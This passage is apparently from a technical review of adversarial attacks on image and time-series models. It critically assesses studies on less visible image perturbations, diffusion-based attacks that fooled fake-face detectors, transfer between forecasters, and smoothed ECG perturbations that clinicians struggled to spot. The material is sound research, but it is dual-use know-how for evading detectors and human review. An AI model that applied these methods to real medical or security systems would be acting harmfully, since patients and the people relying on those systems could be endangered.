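*Adversarial Example Soups* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reduced visible noise without any penalty by running an attack ten times on the same photograph and averaging the results. The runs used either slightly different settings or the same settings with fresh randomness. If every run raises a pixel by 16 levels, the average keeps the full change, but if half raise it by 16 and half lower it by 16, the changes cancel. The average always stays within the budget because each of the ten images does.

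Averaging works best for attacks whose runs differ a lot. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and slightly varied settings, it cut the LPIPS of DIM from 0.133 to 0.061 and raised its average success on ten victims, most of them defences, from 25.7% to 37.3%. For MI-FGSM, which has no random transformations, LPIPS fell only from 0.135 to 0.104. (These LPIPS scores aren't comparable with those of Dai and colleagues, who measured 0.289 for ordinary MI-FGSM with a different surrogate.)

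Yang and colleagues describe the gains as free, because researchers already run an attack many times to tune it. An attacker using settings someone else has tuned would need to run the attack ten times. Some of the improvement in transfer may come from the extra computation, since DIM does better when it averages gradients over more copies at each step. The visual improvement is harder to explain that way. Averaging doesn't always help transfer, and it sometimes reduced the success of PGN, which already averages gradients over many nearby points.

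### Limits based on human vision

The same change in pixel values looks larger in some colours than in others. Measures of perceptual colour difference correct for this. Some attacks limit the perceived difference instead of the numerical one, so they can make larger changes where the eye is less sensitive. According to Dai and colleagues, researchers have mostly tested such attacks on the model whose gradients the attacker used, and have paid much less attention to whether the advantage holds when the images are used against other models.

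Their own comparison included PS Attack, which is designed for transfer and uses estimates of the smallest change a person would notice. It also included CAME, which uses heatmaps from several models to decide where to put the perturbation, and TESSER, which smooths the perturbation. All the attacks used a vision transformer as the surrogate. At an average success rate of about 63%, PS Attack had an LPIPS of 0.320, compared with 0.156 for CAME, 0.162 for TESSER and 0.042 for OPS with ST. PS Attack also had the worst NIQE score.

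Models of human vision may still be useful to an attacker. PS Attack probably transfers less well for a given budget, so it needs a larger perturbation to reach 63%. The same limits might work better with a stronger attack such as OPS.

### Changing the image through a diffusion model

Attacks based on diffusion models usually change an image's latent code instead of adding a pattern directly to its pixels. In Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, the latent code is a compressed list of numbers that a decoder turns back into pixels. A small change to this code can alter textures or shading across many pixels in a coordinated way, which may look more natural than speckle.

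Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization*, combined this idea with momentum, random transformations and multiple surrogates. Their attack

1. encodes the picture and runs the generator backwards for one or two of its 20 steps, which gives a slightly noisy latent code;
2. adds a small change to the code, then removes the noise and decodes the result into an image;
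3. computes the surrogates' loss on randomly transformed versions of that image, plus a penalty for differing from the original;
4. backpropagates through the decoder and the noise-removal steps to update the change to the code.

The attack repeats steps 2 to 4, gradually allowing larger changes to the code. Because the budget limits changes to the code rather than to individual pixels, it doesn't correspond directly to a per-pixel limit such as 16/255.

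This attack won a 2025 contest with 13 teams, in which the aim was to make classifiers of fake images label AI-generated faces as real. The score rewarded both success and a high SSIM. In a separate test with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, Pei and colleagues compared it with an ordinary pixel attack:

| Attack | Success (%) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack, 4/255 | 5.2 | 0.863 |
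| Pixel attack, 8/255 | 15.4 | 0.788 |
| Pixel attack, 16/255 | 43.4 | 0.603 |
| Latent-code attack | 100 | 0.781 |

At almost the same SSIM, the latent-code attack succeeded on every image, while the pixel attack succeeded on about one in seven. But Pei and colleagues don't name the pixel attack, so it may have been weak. They also tested only one victim model and used one visual measure, with no human viewers. An SSIM of 0.781 is not especially high, and SSIM may miss a changed facial feature that a person would notice at once.

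Earlier diffusion attacks differ in what they change. According to Pei and colleagues, DiffAttack was the first to perturb the latent code, AdvDiff guides the generator towards the wrong class as it produces an image, and Diff-PGD uses a diffusion model to clean up the image during an otherwise ordinary gradient attack. All three need a large generator as well as a surrogate model. Dai and colleagues estimate that DiffAttack takes about ten times as much computation as the attack it builds on.

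### Are less visible images harder for software to detect?

A perturbation that is harder to see is not necessarily harder for software to detect. Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing this when they trained a ResNet-18 to identify which attack had produced an image. They applied all 24 attacks to 500 photographs, then used 400 adversarial images per attack for training and 100 for testing. The network identified the right attack 60.4% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing, and the right type of attack 75.6% of the time.

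The network's results partly agree with the students' ratings. It perfectly identified CDA, BIA and similar attacks, which the students had rated the worst. It often failed to identify attacks that transform the input, some of which look almost as clean as PGD. However, these attacks may be hard to tell apart only because they leave similar patterns, and software might still easily distinguish all of them from clean images. The test included no clean images, so it provides neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate.

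An attack can also be noticed from the victim model's outputs. Almost all of CDA's images made the model output "harp", so someone monitoring the outputs could become suspicious without examining the images. Reducing the images' LPIPS would not prevent this if the model still gave the same output every time.

Neither Dai's team nor Yang's tested its cleaner images on a detector. Averaging removes changes that vary from run to run but keeps those common to every run, which a detector might learn to recognise. Diffusion attacks may replace pixel noise with traces of the image generator. Pei and colleagues' success in the deepfake contest doesn't rule this out, because they computed their images specifically to fool classifiers that look for such traces. A fair test would train a detector on images from both ordinary and less visible attacks, fix its false-positive rate, and compare how often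 it detects each kind when the attacks have the same success rate.

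## How do attacks transfer between time-series models?

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a heart recording or the hourly readings of an electricity meter. Researchers have attacked two main kinds of time-series model. A classifier gives a whole series one label, such as "normal heartbeat". A forecaster takes the most recent values, called its input window, and predicts the next H values.

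The definitions for image classifiers also work for time-series classifiers, with time steps in place of pixels. A forecaster has no label to get wrong, so an untargeted attack usually raises the mean squared error between the forecast ŷ and the values y that actually follow:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} (\hat{y}_h - y_h)^2$$

Studies of forecasters therefore report how much the error grows, not the share of inputs that fail.

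Recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, read a series one step at a time and keep a running memory. Convolutional networks and many transformers process short stretches of the series, as they process patches of pixels in an image. State-space models also carry a memory forward, but update it with linear equations designed for long series.

### Early transfer tests on classifiers

Most research on time-series classifiers uses the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled datasets from the University of California, Riverside. Some of its series are not measurements over time. For example, one dataset contains light spectra of coffee, which classifiers use to tell Robusta beans from the more valuable Arabica.

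Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, ran FGSM and I-FGSM on 85 UCR datasets, with ε = 0.1 and a convolutional ResNet as the surrogate. FGSM lowered the ResNet's accuracy by an average of 43.2%, and I-FGSM by 56.9%. The same altered series lowered the accuracy of a fully convolutional network (FCN) trained on the same data by 38.2% for FGSM and 42.8% for I-FGSM. FGSM therefore kept roughly nine tenths of its effect, and I-FGSM roughly three quarters.

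I-FGSM lost more of its effectiveness in transfer than FGSM did, as in the image benchmark, but it was still the stronger attack. The two networks were probably too similar for the extra iterations to reduce transfer much. Both use filters that span eight, five and three time steps, and both average their features over time before classification.

Short series were harder to attack. On a dataset of Italian electricity demand with 24 values per series, the attacks needed an ε of at least 0.3 to fool the ResNet on one example. This fits the linear example from the first section, in which the damage grows with the number of coordinates.

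Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, attacked a classifier that has no gradient. The classifier gives a series the label of the most similar training example. It measures similarity by dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches or compresses parts of two series to line them up before comparing them, so two heartbeats with the same shape count as similar even if one peaks slightly later.

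The attacker first trains a surrogate model, called the student, on labels from the victim model, as in Papernot and colleagues' attack on remote image classifiers. A second network then learns to generate an adversarial example from a time series and the student's gradient. It is trained to make the student output a chosen class while keeping changes to the series small.

The method produced some adversarial examples on all 42 datasets tested, but the number varied widely. In black-box attacks on an FCN, it found 761 for one set of engine recordings and three for another dataset about cars. Karim and colleagues report these counts without an average success rate, and contradict themselves on whether the FCN or the DTW classifier was more vulnerable to black-box attacks. The changes were also large, with a root-mean-square of about 0.34 on the engine recordings, more than three times the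 largest change Ismail Fawaz and colleagues allowed at any time step.

Their clearest evidence on transfer is that the white-box attack on the FCN found significantly more adversarial examples than the black-box attack on the same network. The white-box attack was the only one that used the victim's own gradient instead of a student's. For the DTW classifier, giving the student the victim's probabilities instead of only its labels made no significant difference.

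*Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* (2020) extended the method to series with several measurements per time step. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (2022) noted that the original method finds few adversarial examples on many datasets, even in the white-box setting.

### Contradictory changes in overlapping windows

A forecaster that runs every hour moves its input window forward by one reading each time, so the same reading appears in many windows. An attack that treats each window as a separate input may raise that reading in one window and lower it in the next, a problem that doesn't arise with images.

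For example, suppose a forecaster uses three hourly readings at a time. Window A covers hours 1 to 3, and window B covers hours 2 to 4. The reading for hour 3 is 100, and the attacker may change it by up to 10%. The gradient of the loss with respect to that reading is +0.2 in window A and −0.5 in window B. FGSM therefore changes the reading to 110 in A and 90 in B. If the loss is roughly linear over this range, it rises by 2 in A and 5 in B, or 7 in total.

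An attacker who tampers with the meter can't give hour 3 a different value in each window, because the meter records only one value for that hour. A reading of 110 in both windows would change the losses by +2 and −5, so the total would fall by 3. A reading of 90 would raise the total by 3, which is the best the attacker can do. Choosing between the two readings at random would gain nothing on average.

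An attacker who intercepts every request to the forecaster could send different values for the same past reading, but anyone who compared consecutive requests would see the change.

### Adding up gradients for each time step

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, proposed a remedy in February 2026. Their attack gives each time step t a single change pₜ, which every window containing that time step must share. It starts with no changes and then repeats four steps:

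1. Add the current changes to the series and cut it into windows.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each window.
3. For each time step, add up its gradient entries from all the windows that contain it.
4. Update the change in the direction of the sum, with momentum, and limit it to a fraction ε of the original reading.

The third step computes

$$g_t = \sum_{i \,:\, t \in \text{window } i} \frac{\partial\, \text{loss}_i}{\partial v_t}, \qquad |p_t| \le \varepsilon\, |v_t|$$

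where vₜ is the reading at time t. In the example, the sum for hour 3 is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the attack lowers the reading in both windows. It needs only one gradient per window in each round, the same as I-FGSM.

Su and colleagues compare this to image attacks that average gradients over transformed copies of an image. Here the overlapping windows serve as the copies, so the attacker doesn't have to create any. In a white-box test, one round did almost as much damage as many, which suggests that adding up the gradients matters more than momentum or repetition.

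Su and colleagues tested transfer between four forecasters: FreTS (a network without recurrence, convolution or attention), SegRNN (recurrent), TimesNet (convolutional) and iTransformer. The datasets cover electricity transformers (ETT), electricity consumption and road traffic. Each model predicted 96 values from the previous 96, and the attacker could change every reading by up to 10%. To make the older attacks consistent, they chose one of the contradictory changes at random for each time step.

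With FreTS as the surrogate on ETT, FGSM raised the average error of the other three models by 5.7%, and the new attack raised it by 8.1%. The table shows the average rise in the victim models' mean squared error across all four surrogates.

| Attack | ETT (%) | Electricity (%) | Traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.28 | 4.39 | 0.58 |
| I-FGSM | 4.21 | 3.72 | 0.58 |
| MI-FGSM | 4.31 | 4.14 | 0.58 |
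| Su and colleagues' attack | 6.48 | 7.99 | 2.09 |

The new attack clearly does better, but random choice is a weak way to adapt the other attacks. As in the example, it may pick the direction that helps in fewer windows or by a smaller amount. Moving each reading in the direction that helps in more windows would have been a fairer baseline.

All the effects are small. A 6.48% rise in mean squared error increases its square root, the typical size of an error, by only about 3%. There is also no comparison with random noise of up to 10%, so we don't know how much of the rise any disturbance of that size would cause.

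Oddly, a search-based attack that barely affected the other models on the traffic data lowered SegRNN's error by 3.8%, and most attacks from other surrogates lowered it too. Something other than transfer probably explains these drops, which pull down the traffic averages.

FreTS and SegRNN were better surrogates than TimesNet and iTransformer on every dataset. On ETT, for example, the new attack raised the victims' error by 8.1% with FreTS and 9.0% with SegRNN, compared with 4.0% with TimesNet and 4.7% with iTransformer. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transfer better from simple surrogates, and this may be another case of that, although Su and colleagues did not measure how simple or smooth the models were.

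#### The cost of consistency

Su and colleagues also tested the older attacks on the traffic data without requiring their changes to be consistent across windows, using TimesNet as the surrogate. FGSM then raised TimesNet's own error by 85.9%, compared with 3.8% when the changes had to be consistent. White-box tests that attack each window separately can therefore greatly overstate the damage someone could do by tampering with a shared record.

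FGSM's freedom to make contradictory changes hardly helped its attacks transfer from TimesNet to the other three models. FGSM raised their error by an average of 0.17%, while the new attack, which kept its changes consistent, raised it by 0.87%. The contradictory changes probably fitted details of TimesNet that the other models didn't share.

In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied six forecasters pretrained on data from many fields and found that the readings closest to the forecast were generally the most vulnerable. This may help explain why attacks weaken so much when they must change a reading the same way in every window. Each reading is the latest in only one window and moves further back as the windows advance, so a shared change is in the most sensitive position only once.

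Their white-box attacks, computed separately for each input, did far more damage than Su and colleagues' transferred ones. On one solar-power dataset, PGD increased the error of the forecaster TimesFM by about 49 times its clean value, averaged over a range of large perturbation budgets. Other attacks made forecasts follow a chosen pattern, such as a reversed trend or a slow upward drift.

A forecaster that PGD damaged little wasn't always robust. PGD increased the error of TimeMoE, which sends each input through only some of its parts, by at most 81%. But a query-based attack did more damage on all eight datasets, so TimeMoE's gradients were probably a poor guide to its weaknesses. It might therefore also make a poor surrogate. Two other forecasters, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, convert their inputs into discrete values, which makes their gradients hard to use. An attacker would have to query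 them or transfer an attack from another model.

The two studies report opposite effects of longer input windows. Zhang and colleagues found that extending the window from 128 to 512 values made the error under PGD more than seven times as large when the attacker could change half the values. Su and colleagues found that attacks became weaker as the window grew from 48 to 120. The studies differ in both their models and the attacker's task. When changes must be consistent across windows, each change has to work in more windows at once as the window gets longer.

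The main practical limit of Su and colleagues' attack is that it requires future data. To choose the change for one reading, it uses all the later windows that contain that reading, along with the true values that follow those windows. With windows and forecasts of 96 steps, it needs data from up to 191 steps after the reading. Researchers can use the attack to measure how vulnerable a forecaster is on recorded data, but nobody could compute it in this form as the readings arrive.

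### Networks that generate perturbations

Attacks such as I-FGSM compute several gradients for every new series. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, August 2026) instead trains a network in advance to produce the perturbation directly. Karim and colleagues had also trained such a network, but theirs still needed the student model's gradient for each series.

If G is the generator network, the perturbation is

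$$\delta = \varepsilon \tanh(G(x)) \ \text{ in training}, \qquad \delta = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(G(x)) \ \text{ in use}$$

The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no time step changes by more than ε. It is also smooth, so gradients can pass through it during training. When the attacker uses the generator, the sign function pushes each change to the limit.

Basic GENADA trains a generator to make the victim model output the wrong one of two labels, keeping the victim's parameters fixed. Each training step requires backpropagation through the victim, so this is a white-box attack, although it doesn't need the victim's gradients after training. An iterative version applies the generator several times, making a small change each time.

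Baronov and colleagues tested three victim models, including ResCNN, a convolutional network, and PatchTST, a transformer. They used three two-class UCR datasets: PowerCons (electricity use), GunPoint (hand movements) and Strawberry (food spectra). The fooling rate is the share of series whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

| Dataset and victim | I-FGSM (%) | GENADA, one pass (%) | GENADA, iterative (%) |
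|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 11.3 | 18.5 | 67.4 |
| PowerCons, PatchTST | 67.4 | 66.1 | 57.2 |
| PowerCons, ResCNN | 88.7 | 45.6 | 74.4 |
| GunPoint, LSTM | 82.0 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
| GunPoint, PatchTST | 96.9 | 77.3 | 90.7 |
| GunPoint, ResCNN | 98.9 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
| Strawberry, LSTM | 87.3 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
| Strawberry, PatchTST | 89.3 | 95.1 | 90.0 |
| Strawberry, ResCNN | 96.9 | 97.3 | 53.0 |

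GENADA's main advantage over I-FGSM is speed. I-FGSM averages 79.9% over the nine cases, compared with 70.8% for one-pass GENADA and 73.7% for the iterative version. The comparison still favours GENADA, because each of its figures comes from the best of several generator architectures. GENADA's largest win, against the LSTM on PowerCons, is also doubtful, because I-FGSM probably wasn't working properly there. It fooled that model far less often than one-step FGSM did (11.3% compared with 36.1%).

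The budget was between 0.3 and 0.4, at least three times the value Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used, although the two studies may have scaled their data differently.

Baronov and colleagues write that their generators remain effective when the generator and the victim have different architectures, and that this supports black-box use. This is not transfer in the usual sense, which would require training the generator against one classifier and testing it on another. A transformer can learn to generate perturbations for an LSTM, but if it learned from the LSTM's gradients, the LSTM is not an unseen victim. The fooling rates in the table don't measure how well a generator would work against a classifier it wasn't trained on.

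A second way to train the generator needs the victim's gradients only at the start. The attacker runs I-FGSM once on every training series and saves the perturbations, and the generator then learns to imitate them. An attacker without access to the victim could compute these perturbations on a surrogate, but the result would then depend on how well they transferred. Imitation worked best on Strawberry, the largest dataset, where a generator using the state-space model S4 surpassed I-FGSM on two victims. S4 served only as a generator, so these tests didn't measure how vulnerable state-space models are to attack.

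### Attacks in real time

An attacker who alters a live signal can see only its past and change only its future, which is a stricter limit than consistency. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) defined this problem in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*. If computing and sending a change takes d time steps, the change at time t can depend only on values up to t − d − 1. Waiting lets the attacker learn more about the signal but leaves less of it to change.

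Gong and colleagues attacked a network that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "yes" and "stop". The attacker could add five bursts of noise, each a hundredth of a second long, and had to choose when to play them. Gong and colleagues first used the network's confidence scores to run a slow search for good burst times on more than 20,000 complete recordings. They then trained a recurrent network to predict those times from the part of a recording that had played so far.

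At the highest volume, the real-time attack changed the network's answer 43.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the search that had access to the whole recording. The real-time attack worked about as well (42.2%) on recordings that had not been used to train the network. Both results are for the same network that the attacker had queried, so this tested the attack on new recordings rather than its transfer between models.

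The bursts missed the times found by the search by an average of 0.114 seconds, but the network's predictions were off by 0.109 seconds even after it had heard the full recording. Most of the error therefore came from the network's imperfect imitation of the search, rather than from not knowing the rest of the recording. The noise was audible, though Gong and colleagues thought it sounded like ordinary interference from a loudspeaker.

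In April 2026, *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues) applied the idea to forecasts of household electricity use. Its white-box attack keeps only recent data and changes the input at fewer than 10% of time steps. It attacks when the forecaster's prediction interval, the range in which the next value should fall, is unusually wide.

The attack picks moments when the forecaster's interval is wide. A wide interval normally means low confidence, so these seem to be the moments when the forecaster is least certain. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe them as the moments when it is most confident, although their own explanation of the method says that intervals widen in volatile periods.

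In the main result, attacking uncertain moments made the error at the attacked time steps up to 2.42 times as large as under an attack that didn't select its moments. Forecasts are likely to be worse at uncertain moments even without an attack, so the ratio doesn't show how much of the difference the attack caused unless the clean error at the same time steps is also known. The test also used a single convolutional forecaster, so it provides no evidence about transfer.

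### Bank transactions and speech

A bank's record of a customer is also a sequence, but much of it is discrete, so an attacker can't change a category such as "supermarket" by 2% as they could a meter reading. The model turns each category into a list of numbers, so the attacker can still use gradients to find a direction, but must then choose a real category, and the nearest one may not have the intended effect. The attacker also can't change past payments, so a realistic attack adds a few new transactions instead of slightly altering every entry, and ε no longer describes its size. The attack transfers if the same added transactions also mislead a model trained separately on similar records.

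Speech is continuous, so an attacker can make small changes at every time step, but for a long time adversarial recordings transferred poorly between speech recognisers. Targeted attacks, which have to produce a whole chosen sentence instead of one label, transferred especially poorly. Targeted recordings made on one large model pretrained on unlabelled audio can now work on another such model. Similar pretraining may lead these models to rely on the same fragile features, which would fit the data explanation of transfer.

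## How are attacks on time series made harder to detect?

People usually see a time series as a line on a graph, where a sudden jump in a smooth line is easy to notice. In a photograph, texture can hide a change of 16 brightness levels. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) illustrated the difference by changing one pixel of a photograph and one time step of a heartbeat recording by the same proportion, about 38%. The altered pixel was hard to find, while the heartbeat had an obvious spike.

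### Why sign-based steps leave a sawtooth

FGSM moves the value at every time step up or down by the full ε. Suppose the curve is flat at zero for six consecutive time steps, ε is 0.1, and the gradient's signs at those steps are +, +, −, +, −, −. The altered values are then 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, and the line jumps by 0.2 wherever the sign changes. If the sign stays the same for longer stretches, the result looks like a square wave.

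I-FGSM takes smaller steps, but the changes at many time points still end up at −ε or +ε. In *Time series adversarial attacks*, Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) ran it for 1,000 iterations and found that clipping often produced a sawtooth between these limits. A smaller ε reduces the height of the sawtooth but also makes the attack less successful. Baronov and colleagues' one-pass generator also pushes every change to the limit and has the same problem.

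The jumps are most visible where the original series varies little. *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) plots an example in which I-FGSM roughly preserved the shape of a stretch with values from 0 to 1. In a flatter stretch, it added clearly visible fluctuations between −0.1 and 0.1.

An attacker could follow the gradient instead of its sign. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) proves that, when the loss is roughly linear, this raises the loss more than following the sign does, for perturbations of the same overall length. Following the gradient also shifts the series less in total over each stretch where the gradient keeps the same sign. But the perturbation is only as smooth as the gradient, so a few time steps with very large gradient entries would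 become spikes.

### Smoothed perturbations for electrocardiograms

Square waves are especially suspicious in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, because a heart can't produce them. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, therefore built smoothing into the attack. Their perturbation is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \theta * K_i$$

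where θ is a list of numbers that the attacker can choose freely within ±ε, and θ∗Kᵢ replaces each entry with a weighted average of its neighbours. The five sets of weights are bell-shaped and cover between 5 and 19 time steps. The attack starts from an ordinary PGD perturbation and takes 40 more steps, each of which changes θ to raise the loss of the smoothed result.

Smoothing a finished perturbation could destroy it, because averaging nearly cancels neighbouring changes of +ε and −ε. When the smoothing is part of the optimisation, the gradient passes through it, so the optimisation moves towards broader changes that remain after averaging.

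The attack targeted a 13-layer convolutional network that had won a 2017 contest for classifying heart rhythms. The network sorted recordings of 9 to 60 seconds into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), other rhythms and noise, with 88% accuracy. The smoothed attack made the network misclassify 74% of the test recordings it had previously classified correctly.

Two clinicians, one a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, then examined the recordings. On average, they judged that the original and altered versions showed the same type of rhythm in 246.5 of 250 pairs. In a separate test, they saw an original beside an altered copy and had to pick out the altered one, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. They were right 95% of the time for ordinary PGD and 62% for the smoothed attack.

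Smoothing clearly helped, but Han and colleagues go too far in calling the results indistinguishable from real recordings. The specialist picked out 65% of the smoothed examples and the other clinician 59%. Someone guessing on 100 pairs would get at least 65 right less than 1% of the time. Clinicians at work, however, don't have the original to compare with the recording and don't know that someone may have altered it, so they would probably notice fewer attacks than in this test.

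*ECGadv* (2019) reports weaker evidence. Three cardiologists classified a shuffled set of 48 original and altered recordings, and gave every altered recording the same label as its original. This shows that the attack didn't change their diagnoses, but not that they failed to notice it. They thought instrument noise might have caused the small disturbances, so they had seen at least some of them. They may have ignored the disturbances because they judged the rhythm by the intervals between peaks, while most of the changes were in the valleys.

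Han and colleagues tested the attack only on the network whose gradients it used. To show that their examples weren't isolated points, they took one example, added random noise with a standard deviation of half the budget, and smoothed the result again. The network misclassified all 1,000 variants. If flat regions of high loss help image attacks to transfer, smoothed ECG attacks might transfer too, but confirming this would require testing them on a second network.

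### Penalising jumps between neighbouring changes

Pialla and colleagues' smooth gradient method discourages jumps with a penalty term. It looks for the perturbation that minimises

$$-\mu\, D_{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big) + \alpha \lVert \delta \rVert + \lambda \sum_{t} |\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t|$$

The first term rewards a large difference between the classifier's probabilities before and after the attack, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second limits the overall size of the perturbation. The third, a fused-lasso penalty, adds up the jumps between neighbouring changes. All three weights were 1 in the main tests.

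For example, a perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 for ten time steps has nine jumps of 0.2, for a total of 1.8. One that stays at +0.1 for ten time steps and is zero elsewhere has the same length but only two jumps of 0.1, for a total of 0.2. The penalty is therefore much smaller for the constant perturbation than for the alternating one.

However, this penalty doesn't favour gentle slopes over steep edges. A rise of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the penalty whether it happens at once or over ten time steps, so a few abrupt jumps may remain. Pialla and colleagues instead measure smoothness by averaging the squared changes in slope, (xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁)². By that measure, the sudden rise is 100 times worse than the gradual one. An attack could use this measure as its penalty, although they didn't test that.

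On the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, the smooth gradient method fooled the classifier InceptionTime about as often as I-FGSM did, with a shorter perturbation on most datasets. Its altered series also ranked smoothest among the attacks compared. But the smoothness penalty made the method less successful, which the comparison with I-FGSM does not show. Without the penalty, the method succeeded more often on almost every dataset, and increasing the penalty's weight reduced success on both datasets used to test this.

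There is little evidence that people can't see the changes. Pialla and colleagues plotted the attacks on one food spectrum and judged that only the smooth perturbation was invisible. It was the longest of the perturbations shown, so a short perturbation is not necessarily hard to see.

Pialla and colleagues also trained a small network to tell clean series from attacked ones. It was correct 62.0% of the time for I-FGSM and 54.5% for the smooth gradient method, where guessing would score 50%. They conclude that smooth perturbations are harder for both software and people to detect. The lower accuracy on the smooth attack supports this, but a detector that is only 62.0% accurate on I-FGSM's sawtooth perturbations is a weak test, and they acknowledge that a deeper network might do better.

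A smooth perturbation can also go unnoticed because it has turned the series into a genuine example of another class. Few people can tell a food spectrum's class from a graph, so Pialla and colleagues checked by giving each altered series the class of its nearest neighbour. On most of the datasets they checked, the class usually stayed the same. On three, however, all the altered series were assigned to a single class, so the classifier's new predictions may have been correct.

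### Staying close to the original class

TSFool uses a measure designed to catch such cases. The camouflage coefficient of an altered series x* that belongs to class i, but which the classifier assigns to class j, is

$$C(x^*) = \frac{\lVert x^* - m_i \rVert \,/\, d_i}{\lVert x^* - m_j \rVert \,/\, d_j}$$

where m is the average of all the test series in a class and d is their average distance from it. Suppose x* is at distance 3 from the average of its own class, whose members are typically at distance 2, and at distance 8 from the average of the wrong class, whose members are typically at distance 4. The coefficient is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Lower values are better for the attacker. Wang and colleagues count a value above 1 as a partial failure, because the series is then closer to the class that the classifier chose.

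One attack starts with a series that the classifier already gets wrong even though it lies well inside its true class. The attack then takes the nearest correctly classified series from that class and moves it towards the misclassified one, stopping just before the classifier's prediction changes. A little random noise then moves it across the decision boundary. Most of the change comes from blending two real series, so it should look more natural than a perturbation built from gradient signs.

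This works only if the classifier already makes suitable mistakes, and the attacker can't choose which series to alter. TSFool's success rate therefore can't be compared with that of an attack that has to work on any given input. The method was designed for recurrent networks, on the grounds that their gradients are hard to obtain, but Baronov and colleagues ran I-FGSM, a gradient-based attack, directly on LSTMs.

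The coefficient is also a poor measure of visible artefacts. A single spike barely changes a long series' distance from either class average, so the altered series can score very well even if the spike is as obvious as the altered heartbeat in Wang and colleagues' illustration. Averages also poorly describe classes whose members peak at different times, because averaging blurs the peaks together.

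### Limits on local variation and similarity

Kim and colleagues designed their trend-adaptive interval attack (TIA) to address the problem of stretches where the series varies little. TIA extends I-FGSM in two ways. It changes only the intervals where the gradient is large, and once the classifier's answer is wrong, it penalizes changes above a local limit. This limit is ε multiplied by the series' local variation and divided by its largest local variation. If ε is 0.1 and a stretch varies a tenth as much as the most variable one, the limit there is 0.01.

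Kim and colleagues tested TIA on 55 UCR datasets and three types of classifier, using a separate detector that measures how irregular a series is. The detector's average accuracy was about 86% for FGSM, 82% for I-FGSM and 62% for TIA. TIA had no access to the detector's gradients, so this is better evidence that it is harder to detect than a test against a detector it was optimised to fool. Still, they designed TIA after studying which features made the older attacks detectable, and a detector that uses other features might catch more of its examples.

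Most of the improvement came from changing fewer time steps. Against the convolutional classifier, the penalty alone reduced detection from 81% to 69%, choosing intervals alone reduced it to 65%, and using both reduced it to 64%.

Changing very few points isn't enough to avoid detection, however. In one example, an attack that didn't limit the size of each change altered only four time steps, but the detector caught it because the changes were so large. TIA altered five time steps of the same series by at most 0.1 each, and the detector missed it.

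Other attacks limit changes to a series' summary statistics, such as its mean and standard deviation. The series can still change a lot within these limits, since shuffling its values keeps both statistics the same but destroys its shape.

Some attacks on forecasting models use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the original and altered series, treated as vectors. Su and colleagues describe an attack by Shen and Li that uses it in place of I-FGSM's usual clipping rule. High similarity can be misleading. If a meter reads 100 throughout and an attacker adds a sawtooth of +10 and −10, the cosine is still 0.995 because the readings are so far from zero.

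Su and colleagues raise a more basic objection to these methods and to others that alter only the most important time steps. They argue that such methods treat each input window separately, so overlapping windows can be inconsistent with each other even when each one looks natural.

### Frequency penalties

A Fourier transform describes a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A trend or a daily cycle appears mainly at low frequencies, while sudden jumps need many high ones. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, used this in a targeted attack that tries to make a forecaster predict a chosen sequence y′. With F for the normalised transform and f for the forecaster, the attack minimises

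$$(1-\alpha)\big[\lVert \delta \rVert + \mathrm{MSE}(f(x+\delta),\, y')\big] + \alpha\big[\,|F(x+\delta) - F(x)| + |F(f(x+\delta)) - F(y')|\,\big]$$

The first bracket keeps the perturbation small and the forecast close to the target. The second does the same for their frequencies.

This penalty doesn't necessarily make the perturbation smooth. Apart from the normalisation, the difference between the two input spectra is the spectrum of δ, and the penalty adds up its entries regardless of frequency. In a window of 100 time steps, a single spike of height 1 has a spectrum that adds up to 100. With the same L2 norm, a slow wave adds up to about 14, and a regular zigzag that reverses at every time step adds up to 10. The penalty therefore discourages isolated spikes but not fast, regular oscillation. Giving high frequencies more weight would fix this.

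The frequency terms made the attack more effective. On one dataset of electrical transformer readings, with the target set 10% above the true values, the forecast's average distance from the target was 0.262 under PGD, 0.210 with only the first bracket and 0.198 with both. The only evidence that the attack was harder to detect is one plotted example with "fewer burrs". Feng and colleagues did not test it against a detector or human viewers.

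### Noise below the hearing threshold

Attacks on speech recognisers can limit the added noise to what a listener won't hear. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. For each short slice of a recording, an attacker can estimate how loud added noise could be at each frequency before a listener would hear it, and penalise only the part above that threshold. If the threshold at some frequency is 40 decibels, noise at 35 decibels is not penalised.

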